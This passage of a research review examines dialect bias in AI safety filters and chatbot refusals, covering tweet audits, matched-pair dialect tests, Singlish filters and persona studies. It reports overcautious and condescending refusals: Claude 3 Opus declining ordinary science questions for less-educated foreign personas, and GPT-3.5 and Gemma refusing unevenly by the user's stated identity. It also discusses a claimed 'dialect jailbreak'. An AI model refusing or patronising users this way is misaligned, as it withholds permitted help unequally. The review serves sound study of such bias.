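Nearly all these audits used Blodgett's model to identify AAE tweets, and it makes mistakes. One of Ghimire's examples of AAE is just "Smh", a common abbreviation for "shaking my head". The model gave it a 90 percent probability of being AAE. Random mistakes like this would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that the dialect model identifies AAE by its vocabulary. If it partly relies on swear words, it will select AAE tweets that contain a lot of swearing, and a toxicity classifier will flag them for the swearing. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Some later research, such as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), uses the same dialect model, so it doesn't necessarily provide an independent check.

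Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label the African Americans' tweets offensive or abusive as the white people's, compared with more than twice as likely when the team used the dialect model to sort tweets. So the gap does not depend entirely on that model. But this test compares races, and many African Americans don't tweet in African American English, so it is also an imperfect measure of dialect.

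In the tweets Davidson and colleagues collected, the form of the N-word that ends in "-a" appeared in about 2.25 percent of AAE tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones. To account for this difference in word choice, they ran a second test only on tweets that contained the word. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. The classifier that had shown the largest gaps labeled 57.8 percent of these AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets.

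The classifier labeled most of the remaining tweets in both groups offensive. In total, it labeled more than 99 percent of the tweets with this word as either hate speech or offensive language, in both groups. A filter that blocked both categories would therefore have treated tweets with the word almost identically in the two groups. AAE speakers would still have lost far more messages because they used the word 15 times as often, usually without hostility.

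The same test with the word "bitch" gave a different result. The classifier trained on the largest dataset again flagged nearly everything, but it labeled 7.4 percent of the AAE tweets hate speech, the more serious category, compared with 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones. The gap would matter in a product such as Mathspace's tutor, where the penalty depends on how severely the software rates a message.

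Sap and colleagues checked whether any one word explained the link between AAE and the human labels. For each word, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlation. Nearly all the correlations persisted. The exception was the label "hateful" in one dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the N-word. Removing one word at a time leaves all the other swear words in place, so this test doesn't rule out swearing in general as the explanation.

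How researchers collected the tweets probably matters too. Sap and colleagues also scored tweets with Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. In the two abuse datasets, built partly by searching for slurs, the correlations between AAE and Perspective's toxicity score were 0.31 and 0.45. The correlation was only 0.06 among random tweets, and the score's correlation with self-reported race was 0.04. There could still be a noticeable gap among the few tweets with high scores, but these weak correlations suggest that the bias is much smaller in everyday messages than in the abuse datasets.

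Resende tried to control for subject matter by using YouTube reviews of acclaimed films, and also analysed interview transcripts. The bias generally persisted, though it was weaker in the interviews than online. Excluding texts with swear words made no significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with Harris and colleagues' finding that using milder words greatly reduced the number of flags, unless the two studies measured different things.

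Resende counted AAE expressions with a dictionary of more than 1,800 entries, and the white interviewees from Ohio used about as many of them per sentence as the Black interviewees did, so the list must include a lot of ordinary English. These checks make it unlikely that swearing and subject matter explain the whole gap, but measuring how much of it is due to dialect requires matched pairs.

### From adult tweets to students' questions

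Resende's film reviews are probably the closest to schoolwork of all the texts in these audits, since reviewers, like students in an English class, discuss a story someone else wrote. Detoxify, a family of open toxicity classifiers, showed a bias on the reviews that was statistically significant but negligible in size.

Nonstandard spelling might still raise toxicity scores. In an example from Resende, changing "I can't forget you" to "Cant fuhgit you" raised the Perspective score from 0.04 to 0.24 and the Detoxify score from 0.03 to 0.76. At a threshold of 0.7, which researchers often use with Perspective, only Detoxify would have flagged the respelled sentence, which is harmless and contains no swear words. This is only one example, and the spelling is more extreme than most students would use, but it shows that a homework question can get a high score without containing an insult.

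The tweets are a better guide to students' casual messages, but even there the gap may be larger or smaller than in the tweets. Students know that a school may be watching, and many write differently to a teacher or tutor.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective, the best known of the classifiers in these audits, will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it, stopped accepting new users in February and will not help existing users move to another service.

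The known users are mainly publishers and online forums. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its customers included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. None of the school chatbots described earlier appears to use Perspective or toxic-bert, although companies publish too little about their filters to rule it out. The classifiers from the two 2019 audits were research models, not products.

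Even Perspective's customers could not be sure that old audits still applied, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. The bias that Sap and colleagues measured in December 2018 may have grown or shrunk since then.

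Perspective could still affect students indirectly. Google and DeepMind, among others, used it to filter pretraining text, which may have contributed to the shortage of AAE in that text. Detoxify also shares training data with Perspective, since it was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. toxic-bert was trained on one of the same sets, and its documentation now recommends Detoxify as its successor. Ghimire has not tested whether Detoxify is fairer, but Resende found that it also scored tweets with AAE expressions as more toxic.

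Many sites are replacing Perspective with language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users who ask about Perspective's closure are advised to make this switch. For schools, OpenAI's moderation service is probably the most relevant alternative, since Khan Academy names OpenAI's technology on a help page about flagged conversations.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, using five million queries. OpenAI's and Amazon's services were slightly better than the rest at catching hate speech that contains no slurs, but all five wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate speech. These results concern particular kinds of content, so they are only indirect evidence about dialect.

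Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer systems against better labels. For each of 300 posts containing one of three slurs, at least five people from the community the slur targets had judged whether the writer was reclaiming the word. Nearly every system did worst on the N-word, agreeing with those people no more often than chance would predict. OpenAI's service often gave high scores for hate or harassment to posts that reclaimed a slur, yet gave many insulting posts with the word "bitch" a hate score near zero.

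WildGuard, an open guardrail model, flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request. It was designed to check requests to a chatbot, and these were standalone social media posts, so the test may understate its accuracy on such requests. But students also type things that are not requests into chatbots, and a filter has to score those too.

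## Tests of safety filters on the same message in two dialects

Researchers usually rewrite a standard English message in a dialect and run both versions through the same filter. These matched pairs avoid the differences in topic that complicated the tweet audits.

Researchers can check for bias with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the filter flags one version and not the other, because pairs it treats alike provide no evidence of bias. For example, a filter might treat the two versions differently in 40 pairs and flag only the nonstandard version in 30 of them. If dialect made no difference, the 40 pairs should divide roughly evenly, like 40 coin tosses, and a result as lopsided as 30 to 10 would be very unlikely.

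Gaps between groups can shrink considerably when the test sentences are matched. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, but no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Among sentences that differed only in the group they named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 wrong flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. Gaps in how often harmful statements were missed mostly remained after matching. The study varied whom a sentence was about, not the writer's dialect, but it gives a reason to distrust gaps in wrong flags measured without matched sentences.

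### Making the pairs

People rarely write the same message in two dialects, so researchers usually convert existing text. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that converts text into 50 English dialects using 189 grammar rules. The rules are based on eWAVE, an atlas in which 87 linguists recorded the grammar of 75 varieties of English.

The program analyses the grammar of a sentence and looks for constructions it can change. One rule produces a Singlish form of the passive by following the subject with "give", the person who acts, and the plain form of the verb, so "Macbeth was killed by Macduff" becomes "Macbeth give Macduff kill". The program applies a rule every time if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60 percent of the time if it is neither obligatory nor rare, and 30 percent of the time if it is rare.

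These rules change grammar but keep most of the vocabulary, which allows the kind of test that Harris and colleagues left for future work. However, the converted text lacks the slang and spellings of real messages.

Ziems and colleagues asked 72 native speakers of ten dialects to judge about 19,000 sentence pairs. All 92 rules with enough judgements to score were right more than 81 percent of the time, and 55 were always right. Accuracy was lower for whole questions. The program correctly converted 82.7 percent of the changed questions in Chicano English, a Spanish-influenced variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States, and 66.1 percent in Indian English, where it makes more changes per sentence. Each change adds a chance of error, so a sentence with four changes, each 90 percent reliable, has only a 66 percent chance of being entirely right. The panel was also uneven, with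 29 speakers of Chicano English and one speaker of urban AAE.

A language model can do the conversion instead. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences in a dialect and asked it to rewrite texts in that dialect. Unlike grammar rules, a language model can also change spelling, vocabulary and tone. Native speakers rated 120 of the results, and the average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were at least 6.02 out of 7. The team also reports that language models used as judges strongly preferred these conversions to Multi-VALUE's, but such judges may prefer text that a language model wrote.

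*DialectLLM* notes that recent work still relies mostly on rules based on eWAVE. Researchers can also start from real dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* translated AAE tweets into standard English and had three native AAE speakers check the quality. With this approach, any awkward wording is more likely to be in the standard English version.

### Three filters and 23,080 prompts

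*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) is the most direct test of filters. Its prompts are requests to an image generator, so they read very differently from questions to a tutor. The study started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English. Using the method from EnDive, GPT-5.4 converted each one into AAE, Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. The study excluded any harmful prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to convert into one or more of the dialects, so the most graphic categories ended up smaller than planned.

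The tests covered three text filters. NSFW-T (for "not safe for work") is an open classifier that flags any text scoring above 0.5. LatentGuard measures how similar a prompt is to a set of harmful concepts and flags it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The third is OpenAI's moderation service, which is the most relevant to schools.

The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter wrongly flagged and the percentage of harmful prompts that it missed.

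| Variety | NSFW-T: wrong flags | NSFW-T: missed | LatentGuard: wrong flags | LatentGuard: missed | OpenAI: wrong flags | OpenAI: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard English | 15.58 | 28.4 | 3.79 | 62.7 | 0.21 | 70.0 |
| AAE | 32.37 | 11.9 | 8.08 | 47.6 | 0.09 | 73.1 |
| Chicano English | 43.75 | 23.9 | 2.83 | 54.8 | 0.21 | 71.8 |
| Singlish | 21.29 | 25.9 | 8.62 | 58.1 | 0.25 | 71.5 |
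| Indian English | 15.70 | 30.6 | 1.29 | 65.4 | 0.17 | 70.2 |
| Jamaican English | 8.04 | 26.8 | 6.46 | 58.3 | 0.17 | 74.6 |

NSFW-T flagged about 374 of the 2,400 harmless prompts when they were written in standard English, 777 in AAE and 1,050 in Chicano English. One prompt, which described a photograph of a bedroom with an unmade bed and an open laptop, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. Nonstandard dialects did not always raise the flagging rate, which barely changed for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English.

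Even in standard English, NSFW-T flagged nearly one in six harmless descriptions, an error rate that would make a tutor unusable. Its results show how large the gap between dialects can get, but they are a poor guide to the gap in a product a school would buy.

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged very few prompts. The counts work out to about 2 in AAE, 5 in Chicano English, 6 in Singlish, and 4 each in Indian and Jamaican English, compared with 5 in standard English. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few flags, the test could easily have missed a real gap in one dialect. Even if the service had flagged the same five prompts in a dialect, plus five more, McNemar's test would have fallen just short of significance despite the doubled rate. Still, the five dialects together had about 21 wrong flags in 12,000 prompts, a slightly lower rate than standard English,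 so these results don't suggest that OpenAI's service over-flags dialect.

That is reassuring only for messages on innocuous subjects. The harmless prompts described animals, food, homes, people, landscapes and vehicles, and Kim and colleagues did not test any with alarming subjects. A question about the murders in *Macbeth* or about contraception would probably score closer to the threshold, where dialect could change the decision.

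OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. It caught 30 percent of them in standard English, but about 10 percent fewer prompts in AAE and 15 percent fewer in Jamaican English. The drops for Chicano English and Singlish were smaller but also statistically significant, while the drop for Indian English was not significant. In a limited test outside English, the service also missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic than in standard German and standard Arabic.

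The low overall catch rate makes OpenAI's service look worse than it is. More than a third of the "harmful" prompts asked for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which the service has no categories for. The rest described scenes, and such descriptions may contain no abusive language.

LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English. Catching harmful prompts is the filter's job, though Kim and colleagues call this increase over-flagging. The filter is unfair because its flags on harmless prompts more than doubled for AAE and Singlish.

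The team also tested two guardrails built into an image generator. One, PromptGuard, adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt. The researchers counted a harmless request as over-censored if PromptGuard made the picture match the request much less well. By that measure, it over-censored about 20 percent of the standard English requests and 40 to 50 percent of those in each dialect, including Indian English. This resembles a silent refusal, because the user gets a picture and no notice that anything went wrong. The measure is crude, since a picture can also match badly because of its style or layout. The other guardrail, which steers the image while it forms, showed almost no dialect gap on harmless requests.

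### Dialect, typos and casual English

To test whether a filter reacts badly to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts. They added enough typos to make each misspelled prompt about as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents text as a list of numbers. They repeated this with five different sets of typos.

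The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, while AAE raised it by 17 points and Chicano English by 28. Unfamiliar text alone therefore can't explain why NSFW-T flagged so many harmless prompts in these two dialects.

Kim and colleagues call the effect of typos negligible in general, but their figures for the other two filters don't support this. For LatentGuard, AAE raised the false positive rate by 4.3 points and the matching typos raised it by 3.1, so most of that gap could be due to unfamiliar text. For OpenAI's service, the share of harm caught fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English and by 2.8 with matching typos. It fell by 3.1 points in AAE and by 1.2 with matching typos. Part of the apparent dialect bias in the OpenAI results is therefore a weakness with any unusual spelling.

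The typo comparison also doesn't control for casual English, because a formal sentence with typos is still formal. GPT-5.4 often made the prompts more casual when it converted them to dialect. For example, it changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell". In a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard, it wrote "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Many teenagers who speak standard English would write that too. The team did not compare the dialect versions with casual standard English, which would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

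The team's main evidence that the filters don't simply penalise unfamiliar grammar is that NSFW-T treated Indian English, a nonstandard variety, like standard English. Indian English is a weak test of this because the team describes it as keeping standard grammar, and the converted harmful prompts were nearly identical to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

The team used models, not native speakers, to check the dialect prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated every prompt back into standard English, and a third model classified 98.5 percent of the results as having the same content as the originals. This is good evidence that the prompts kept their meaning but weaker evidence that they kept their tone, because Gemini may have removed any coarse or casual wording that GPT-5.4 had added.

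### Singlish filters made in Singapore

Two studies from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested filters on Singlish written by people, along with some generated text. They show how well the filters handle Singlish, but they can't isolate the effect of dialect because they did not use matched pairs.

Foo and Khoo (2024) built LionGuard, a filter for Singlish. They collected comments from Singaporean forums and had three language models label 138,000 of them. They compared LionGuard with general-purpose filters of the time using PR-AUC, which summarises across all thresholds how much harm a filter catches and how many of its flags are correct. LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's service 0.675, Perspective 0.588 and Meta's LlamaGuard 0.459.

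At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught 56 percent of the harmful comments, and 74 percent of its flags were correct. LionGuard caught 81 percent, but only 63 percent of its flags were correct. For every 100 harmful comments, OpenAI's service therefore missed 44 and wrongly flagged about 20 harmless ones, while LionGuard missed 19 and wrongly flagged about 48. A school that switched to LionGuard at this setting would catch more threats and pleas for help but wrongly flag more than twice as many harmless messages. LionGuard's higher PR-AUC suggests that a stricter threshold could give a better balance.

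Foo and Khoo attribute many of the other filters' misses to local slang, such as an ethnic slur that comes from the abbreviation of a trade agreement. A filter that wasn't trained on examples of the word as an insult is unlikely to flag it. The comparison favours LionGuard, though, because the same three language models labelled both its training data and the test data. The labels for harder comments are also uncertain. Groups of three people labelled about 12,000 of the comments, and all three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 53 percent of cases.

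In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 newer or updated filters on RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 Singlish texts. The team generated about a fifth of the texts to fool filters. The open models gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did best, with F1 scores of 82, 79 and 79 percent. Amazon's commercial service scored 67 percent, LlamaGuard 4 scored 61 percent and Perspective scored 38 percent. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard may be inflated, because the team gave it the benchmark's own categories as its policy.

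These scores are a very poor measure of how often the filters flagged harmless texts. Since 76.6 percent of the texts were unsafe, a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 score of about 87 percent, higher than any of the 13. The scores better reflect how many unsafe texts the filters missed. Given the share of unsafe texts, Perspective's low score means it missed between 70 and 77 percent of them, depending on how many harmless texts it flagged. By the same arithmetic, gpt-oss-safeguard missed between 10 and 31 percent.

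Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's score of 86 percent on standard English benchmarks with its 47 percent on their own. The second figure is an average over four languages, lowered by very low scores in Malay and Tamil. WildGuard scored 79 percent in Singlish alone, so most of the drop is not due to Singlish.

The study's clearest case of a wrong flag is a Singlish idiom about jumping onto a train track. Singaporeans commonly use it to express frustration, but most of the filters marked it as serious self-harm. A student who used it to complain about an exam could trigger an urgent alert or, on a platform with rules like Mathspace's, a permanent ban. A teacher who knows Singlish could quickly clear up the alert, but an automatic ban would take effect before anyone read the message. The team gives no rate for such mistakes.

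### Disinformation in 50 dialects

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 programs that classify text as real or fake news. The study used Multi-VALUE to convert items from nine existing collections into 50 dialects, producing about 195,000 samples. School chatbots don't normally screen questions for disinformation, but the study covers far more dialects than the others and counts both real items labelled fake and fake items labelled real.

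Most detectors trained only on standard English did slightly worse on human-written items in dialect, with F1 scores 1.4 to 3.6 points lower. They did slightly better on AI-written items in dialect. On human-written text, they mainly missed more fake items, and this was the larger problem in 33 of the 50 dialects. On AI-written text, they wrongly flagged more real items in all 50 dialects, by an average of 0.6 points.

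Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after the conversion to dialect. Of these, 27,020 were wrong flags and 4,169 were misses. The detector's confidence was above 0.95 in 81 percent of the wrong flags, so moderate changes to the threshold would not have removed most of them. Posts from Twitter made up a third of the test data but 72 percent of the wrong flags. This suggests that short, informal messages, which are closest to what students type, may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

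The converted text is sometimes doubtful. One of the team's own examples of a successful conversion turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". The team calls its results a lower bound because real dialect differs from standard English in more ways than grammar. They may be a lower bound for some detectors, but clumsy conversions could also cause errors that a native speaker's own writing would not.

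### Why filters err in opposite directions

A filter learns which features of text tend to accompany harm. If casual or dialect wording often appeared in the harmful part of its training data, that wording will raise the score of a harmless message. This is the most likely explanation for NSFW-T, and Kim and colleagues reproduced its over-flagging by retraining the same kind of model on standard English alone. If a filter instead relies on the usual standard English wording of threats or crimes, rewriting a message in dialect removes some of those cues and lowers the score. That would explain why OpenAI's service missed more harm in dialect, although OpenAI has not published enough about its training to confirm this.

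The disinformation study supports the idea that training data can determine which kind of error a filter makes more often on dialect text. Lucas and colleagues trained a model called RoBERTa only on dialect text, and it wrongly flagged more real items in dialect. When they added standard English to the training data, the same architecture missed more fake items instead.

The effect of dialect also depends on how close a prompt's score is to the filter's threshold. OpenAI's service scored nearly all the harmless prompts well below its threshold, so small changes in score had no visible effect on them, but harmful prompts just above the threshold could drop below it. NSFW-T scored many more harmless prompts close to its threshold, and dialect pushed hundreds of them over. The same change in wording can therefore make one filter flag harmless prompts and another miss harmful ones.

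A filter can also make both errors in the same dialect. One that interprets Singlish poorly may miss a local slur and take an idiom about a train track literally.

These errors don't cancel out when a school chatbot uses several filters in a row and any one of them can block a message. A student's harmless question has to pass every filter, so a single filter that over-flags AAE is enough to cause unequal refusals, even if the next one under-flags AAE.

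## Experiments on refusals by the chatbot model itself

Researchers have mostly tested whether a chatbot model's own refusals depend on who is asking by telling the model something about the user, such as nationality or age, and then asking a question in standard English. Few have written the message itself in dialect. This makes the experiments less informative about schools, because students seldom tell a homework tutor their background but often write the way they talk.

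### Science questions from invented users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 1,000 questions from SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. One biography introduces Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who describes his English as "not fancy, yes?" Another introduces Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'".

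The team counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions the model refused, averaged over the two collections.

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
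| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude 3 Opus refused less-educated foreign users three times as often as it refused users with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused them slightly less often than users with no biography.

Jimmy's biography has many nonstandard forms, such as "ain't" and "talkin'", yet Claude refused less-educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography. Nonstandard English in the biography was therefore not enough to raise refusals. Refusals rose only when a biography combined a foreign background with little schooling, and the examples of that kind also contain learners' errors. The questions were always in standard English, so the experiment did not test how Claude responds to questions written in dialect.

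Some of the refused questions were ordinary science-class questions. One asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude answered "nuclear" when there was no biography, but when the biography described a less-educated Russian user, it said it was not comfortable discussing explosives. It also declined to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the user's stated interests, such as fishing. The bomb refusal looks like the result of an overcautious safety rule. The ovulation refusal is stranger, and would understandably baffle a student who had listed a few hobbies in a profile.

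In a follow-up, the team kept the hobbies and wording of the biographies nearly constant and varied only education and country. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7 percent for a less-educated American and 69.3 percent for a less-educated Iranian. Refusals count against these scores. Llama 3's score also fell, from 88.7 percent with no biography to 74.3 percent for the less-educated American and 66.0 percent for the less-educated Iranian. But it was 67.4 percent for a highly educated American, so lack of schooling may not have been the reason. GPT-4 stayed between 95.4 and 96.2 percent throughout.

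The team also read the refusals and reported condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's responses to less-educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated ones. It isn't clear that all of these were refusals, because some published examples answer the question, including one that tells Alexei in imitation broken English that "bar graph" is right.

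In MIT News' *Study*, Kabbara suggests that training may encourage models to withhold information from users they might misinform. This is plausible, but the team did not test it. The team acknowledges that the biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. Although the team presented the work at a conference in January 2026, the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the 11 percent figure may not hold for current models.

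### Whether newer models do the same

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on current models. The closest check is *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 open models with 15 personas. Its prompts asked how, for example, a Black person or a Muslim person would label a text, so the persona was someone the user asked about, not the user.

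Refusals almost vanished in the newer models from two of the three families. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2-13B refused 87 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.1 percent for Llama 3.2-3B. The newest Qwen models hardly ever refused. In Google's Gemma family, the refusal rate rose from 0.2 percent in Gemma-7B to 13 percent in Gemma 2-9B, though nearly all of Gemma 2-9B's refusals disappeared when the prompt named no group. The choice of model mattered most in this study, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. On a logic task, the average refusal rate across all 16 models was 1.4 percent.

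The same model's refusal rate can vary a lot between studies. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which also used persona prompts, Llama-3.2-3B refused to rate toxicity up to 4 percent of the time. A refusal rate measured on one task is a poor predictor of the rate on another, and none of these tasks resembles tutoring.

*HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models, including newer commercial ones, in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of them, o4-mini 0.03 percent and Gemini-3-Flash none, and no model refused any question in English. This is encouraging for students with questions about health, but the study counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined and gave no useful information, which excludes soft refusals.

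In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English requests to complete a sentence about a person from some social group. It refused none of the corresponding prompts in Swahili, and Gemini refused none in either language. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had learned to react to particular English words for groups of people, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

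A user can set off the same reaction by describing themselves. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B replied to the prompt "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" that it could not provide a response that someone might see as discriminatory. A student drafting a personal essay could easily type that sentence.

### Teenagers

Nearly all users of a school chatbot are children, so the effect of a stated age matters more here than in most products. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested this effect in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, using GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation opened with a five-sentence introduction from an invented user, followed by a sensitive request, such as how people cheat on tests. GPT-3.5 wrote five introductions for each group. The age groups were 13 to 17, 35 to 44 and 55 to 64.

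The team concludes that GPT-3.5 refused younger users more often when they asked for "censored information", meaning information that OpenAI's terms restrict. The detailed comparisons support a narrower claim, that GPT-3.5 refused users near retirement significantly less often than either younger group. The difference between teenagers and people aged 35 to 44 was not significant (p = 0.3), so GPT-3.5 may have been lenient with the oldest users on these requests rather than strict with teenagers.

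The refusals given to teenagers did differ in form. They contained the fewest stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and GPT-3.5 more often changed the subject or gently steered the teenagers elsewhere. This may be kinder, but it is also harder for a teenager to recognise as a refusal.

The team kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one of 22 personas but not for all of them. This selects borderline cases, which are far from ordinary homework and make differences between groups easier to see. A developer might also want a model to be stricter with a 13-year-old who asks for dangerous information. When the team compared two sets of introductions written for the same racial group, refusals of requests for censored information differed significantly between the sets. Some of the age gap could therefore come from the particular five biographies and not from age.

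More generally, the study found that GPT-3.5's refusals depended on what it could infer about the user. It refused right-leaning political requests 76 percent of the time for users who described themselves as liberal and 44 percent of the time for those who described themselves as conservative. The pattern was nearly reversed for left-leaning requests. GPT-3.5 treated fans of American football teams with conservative supporters similarly to declared conservatives. If support for a football team can affect refusals, dialect might too, and Li, Chen and Saphra suggest testing this.

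A stated age can also trigger rules about protecting children. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer an abortion survey as each of 627 invented women. The model refused for 8 to 10 percent of them, more often when the woman was young, less educated or not white. The reason given in some refusals was that the prompt involved a minor. Abortion also comes up in health lessons, and a chatbot tutor that knows a student's age might behave similarly, although answering a student's question differs from playing a character in a survey.

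### One line of dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effect of stating an identity with the effect of writing in dialect. They used about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond to each in one sentence.

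In three versions of the prompt, the user was a male sales executive who said he was Black, white or Singaporean. The other three versions had no biography, and their instructions were in AAE, Singlish or standard English. The unfinished sentence was in standard English in all six versions.

Qwen never refused. The table gives Gemma's refusals out of 2,201 prompts in each version.

| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
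|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| User says he is white | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| Instructions in AAE | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Instructions in plain standard English | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Instructions in Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect sharply lowers refusals, to "near zero", and call this a "dialect jailbreak". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. If they were right, students who write in dialect would have an advantage over their classmates.

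The paper's own counts do not support this for AAE. The prompts with AAE instructions drew far fewer refusals than the prompts in which the user said he was Black, but so did the plain standard English prompts. Deleting the white user's biography cut the refusal rate from 20.7 to 4.5 percent. Most of the supposed effect of dialect therefore comes from leaving out the biography. The statistical analysis cannot separate the two effects because it puts the plain prompts in the same "implicit" category as the two dialects.

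AAE prompts had slightly more refusals than plain standard English prompts, which is the comparison that matters for students. These totals are not enough to show that the gap of 21 soft refusals is more than chance. If the two sets of prompts were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. McNemar's test would be more suitable because both versions used the same unfinished sentences, but it requires knowing which sentences Gemma refused in only one version.

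For Singlish, however, the gap of 16 soft refusals against 95 is far too large to be chance. But the experiment used only one line of Singlish, which asked Gemma to "write one short sentence answer for this prompt can", and Gemma may have responded to the request for an "answer" rather than to the dialect. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing several differently worded lines.

No native speakers wrote the AAE line, and its phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response" looks garbled. Both dialect lines say that the user needs help, while the plain line doesn't, so the versions are not true matched pairs.

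Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard. Most of the rest were replies like "please provide the full prompt", a natural response to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías argue that the missing half can't explain the differences between versions, because the sentences were the same in each. That is correct, but a safety mechanism isn't necessarily the cause. The model may give a chattier reply to a user who introduces himself and asks for help. Li, Chen and Saphra noticed this in GPT-3.5, and Gemma ended one answer to the Black sales executive by wishing him luck with his sales work. None of these rates should be applied to homework, because a student who asks a complete question gives the model less reason to request the full prompt.

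The finding about race is much stronger than the one about dialect. Changing "White" to "Black" in an otherwise identical biography produced 190 more soft refusals, raising the rate from 20.7 to 28.9 percent, a gap of more than six standard errors. The paper's conclusion describes this as a 400 percent increase in the odds of refusal, but the odds calculated directly from those rates rise by about 56 percent. The 400 percent figure comes from a regression that estimates the odds for each unfinished sentence separately, which gives a larger increase when some sentences are much more likely to be refused than others.

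The team also argues that dialect users receive blunter, less sanitised answers, but the measured differences are tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to the Singlish version were 0.016 more negative about the people they described than replies to the plain version, and replies to the AAE version were 0.006 more negative. One quotation given as an example of a blunt reply to dialect, about a politician's conviction for corruption, appears in the appendix as a reply to the plain standard English prompt.

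All the prompts were harmless, so fewer refusals would have been an improvement, not a breach of safety. This experiment did not test whether using a dialect helps a user get harmful answers from a model.

### Whole messages in dialect

Kondapally and colleagues also recorded refusals in their tests, described earlier, of how models rate the writers of tweets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42 percent of prompts that contained an AAE tweet, 39 percent of those that contained the standard English version, and 11 percent of those that contained both. The small GPT-4 model and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost none.

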